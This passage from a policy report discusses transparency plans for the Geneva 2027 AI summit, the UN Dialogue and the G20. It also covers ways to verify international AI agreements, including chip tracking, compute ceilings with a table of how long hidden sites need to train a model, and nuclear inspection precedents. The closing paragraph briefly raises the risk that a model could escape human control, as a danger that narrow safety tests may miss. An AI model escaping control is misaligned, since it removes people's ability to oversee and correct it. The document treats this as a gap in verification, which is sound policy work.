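| Guest list and agenda | All UN members invited; subjects set by resolution | Theme and two priorities; no guest list yet | Four proposed guardrails |
| Observers | Expected, as in 2026; detailed rules not known | Civil society invited; access to leaders' talks not known | No plan known |
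| Summary of closed sessions | Co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue | No plan known | No plan known |
| Delayed release of records | No plan known | No plan known | No plan known |
| Progress on earlier promises | No plan known | Continuity is an aim; no public register yet | No plan known |
| Independent reviewer | No plan known | No plan known | Experts to check developers, not governments |

#### Geneva

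Switzerland has consulted more widely than the table suggests. At its invitation, the foundation ICT4Peace held a workshop in Zurich in April 2026 with 40 participants from government, business, universities and civil society. Only invited people could attend, but anyone could send written comments, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. The organisers' report is public, and ICT4Peace acknowledges that it is not a representative survey.

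The consultations will continue through Road to Geneva, a series of events open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Organisers can announce their own events on the summit's website, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Schneider, in *From New Delhi to Geneva*, adds that the Swiss will try to help groups with fewer resources find their way around the many meetings on AI. These plans are good for inclusion, but they leave open whether anyone will be able to watch the government talks or read a summary of them.

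The best proposals for Geneva so far came from an online workshop that the Swiss communications office co-hosted in May 2026, with more than 65 participants. The Global Network Initiative reported that they wanted a public register of commitments with named owners and deadlines, reviews between summits, and some form of independent monitoring. Participants from Asia suggested that anyone proposing a session should also name an owner and a review process for any promise made there. Swiss officials said they wanted continuity between summits but did not commit to a register.

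The participants discussed the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative as one precedent. Under it, oil and mining companies report what they paid a government and the government reports what it received, so that others can compare the figures. AI companies could likewise report when they gave a model to a safety institute, and the institute could report when it received the model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, such reports would have shown in March 2025 that the British institute had not yet received the model.

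An outside group may have a register of commitments ready before the Swiss do. In February 2026, Partnership on AI promised to track commitments from all four earlier summits and report the status of each commitment. It has the contacts to do this well, but large AI companies helped found it, so someone else should check its findings about those companies.

#### New York and the G20

The UN says it opened registration for the 2026 Dialogue to participants from government, companies, universities and other groups. The 2027 session is unlikely to be less open. The governments' consultations before the session are more important. If the co-chairs publish numbered drafts, as the UN did for the resolution that created the Dialogue, outsiders can follow the changes without attending.

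The British government has already been fairly open about some private talks. Andy Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on a Saturday, and two days later the Prime Minister's Office published their names and his questions, but not their answers. If British officials did the same for each closed G20 session on AI, they would provide the guest list and part of a reasoned summary with almost no extra work.

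### The objection that there is nothing to measure

According to the Peace Research Center Prague, inspectors can quantify nuclear material, but the data and algorithms behind AI are harder to measure, and only computing power is reasonably tangible. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that people can copy technical knowledge and trained models indefinitely, and that AI's strategic value grows by degrees, while a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

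Even people who want to limit computing power disagree about the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international agreements. Four set a ceiling on the number of calculations a company may use to train a model, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference. The lowest is in a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) for a coalition led by the United States and China.

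#### Counting chips

The comparison with nuclear inspections makes the quantities inspectors use seem less arbitrary than they are. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, but critics have long argued that a skilled designer could build one with less. Governments use the figure because inspectors need one, and they could adopt an imperfect figure for AI for the same reason.

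Arms inspectors have also used simple physical checks when they could not measure military strength directly. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. They only had to establish that no truck carried a banned missile.

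The equivalent for AI would probably be the specialised chips that train large models. Few companies can make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a data centre. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced production machines. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors can already inspect known data centres, but this takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

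Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Researchers may know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in, and a survey of large data centres located only 15% of the chips. After further tracing, perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

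Satellites can usually find a site with the power of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, because it needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 could escape notice if its owner is trying to hide it.

Whether such a site matters depends on the ceiling. The times below assume that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40% of its maximum:

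| Hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

If the limit were 10²⁷ calculations, inspectors could mostly ignore sites too small for satellites to find, but at 10²⁴ a developer could break the agreement within a month at a site that looks like a hospital from above. The limit would also have to keep falling, because better algorithms let developers train an equally dangerous model with fewer calculations. The objection is therefore weak for a high limit today but gets stronger with time.

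#### Watching people and protecting secrets

Counting chips would not catch all the important research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could find every cluster of that size.

Scher's main answer is to look at people and records as well. Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier, although their number matters less if AI systems take over the research. His 28 suggestions include whistleblower protection, interviews, code reviews and inspectors based permanently at AI companies. The US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. A less encouraging precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice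 inspection anywhere in another member state, although none has ever done so.

More inspection also reveals more confidential information. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the 1963 nuclear test treaty left out underground tests, which needed intrusive checks. AI companies and their governments could similarly refuse inspectors who might take details of a model with them.

Engineers are trying to design checks that reveal less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data going in and out of a group of AI chips, so that both sides could later verify how the chips had been used without having to trust each other's processors. The design is still an outline, and the device could not find chips that a country had not declared.

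Demand for such tools is growing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

#### Checking one promise at a time

The objection is much stronger against a treaty that limits AI development than against the six measures for summits, because most summit promises can be checked without finding a hidden data centre. A reviewer needs emails, access records and the testers' account to check whether a company gave outside testers a model before release. She could check the shutdown promise in the Paris Call by watching the company's engineers stop a model.

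Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, take a similar approach in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They examine how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that someone can check. They discuss verification through oversight, technical proof and the infrastructure that AI runs on, and warn that some of the methods are much less mature than others.

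Nuclear inspectors also have useful methods that don't involve measuring nuclear material. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assessed 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses. Some of them, such as voluntary reporting and the analysis of published information, could help check AI promises fairly soon.

A specific claim can still be too narrow. A company might prove that it tested whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons, but say nothing about whether the model could escape human control. The reviewer could confirm the claim, but would need repeated tests for both dangers to judge whether the risk had fallen.
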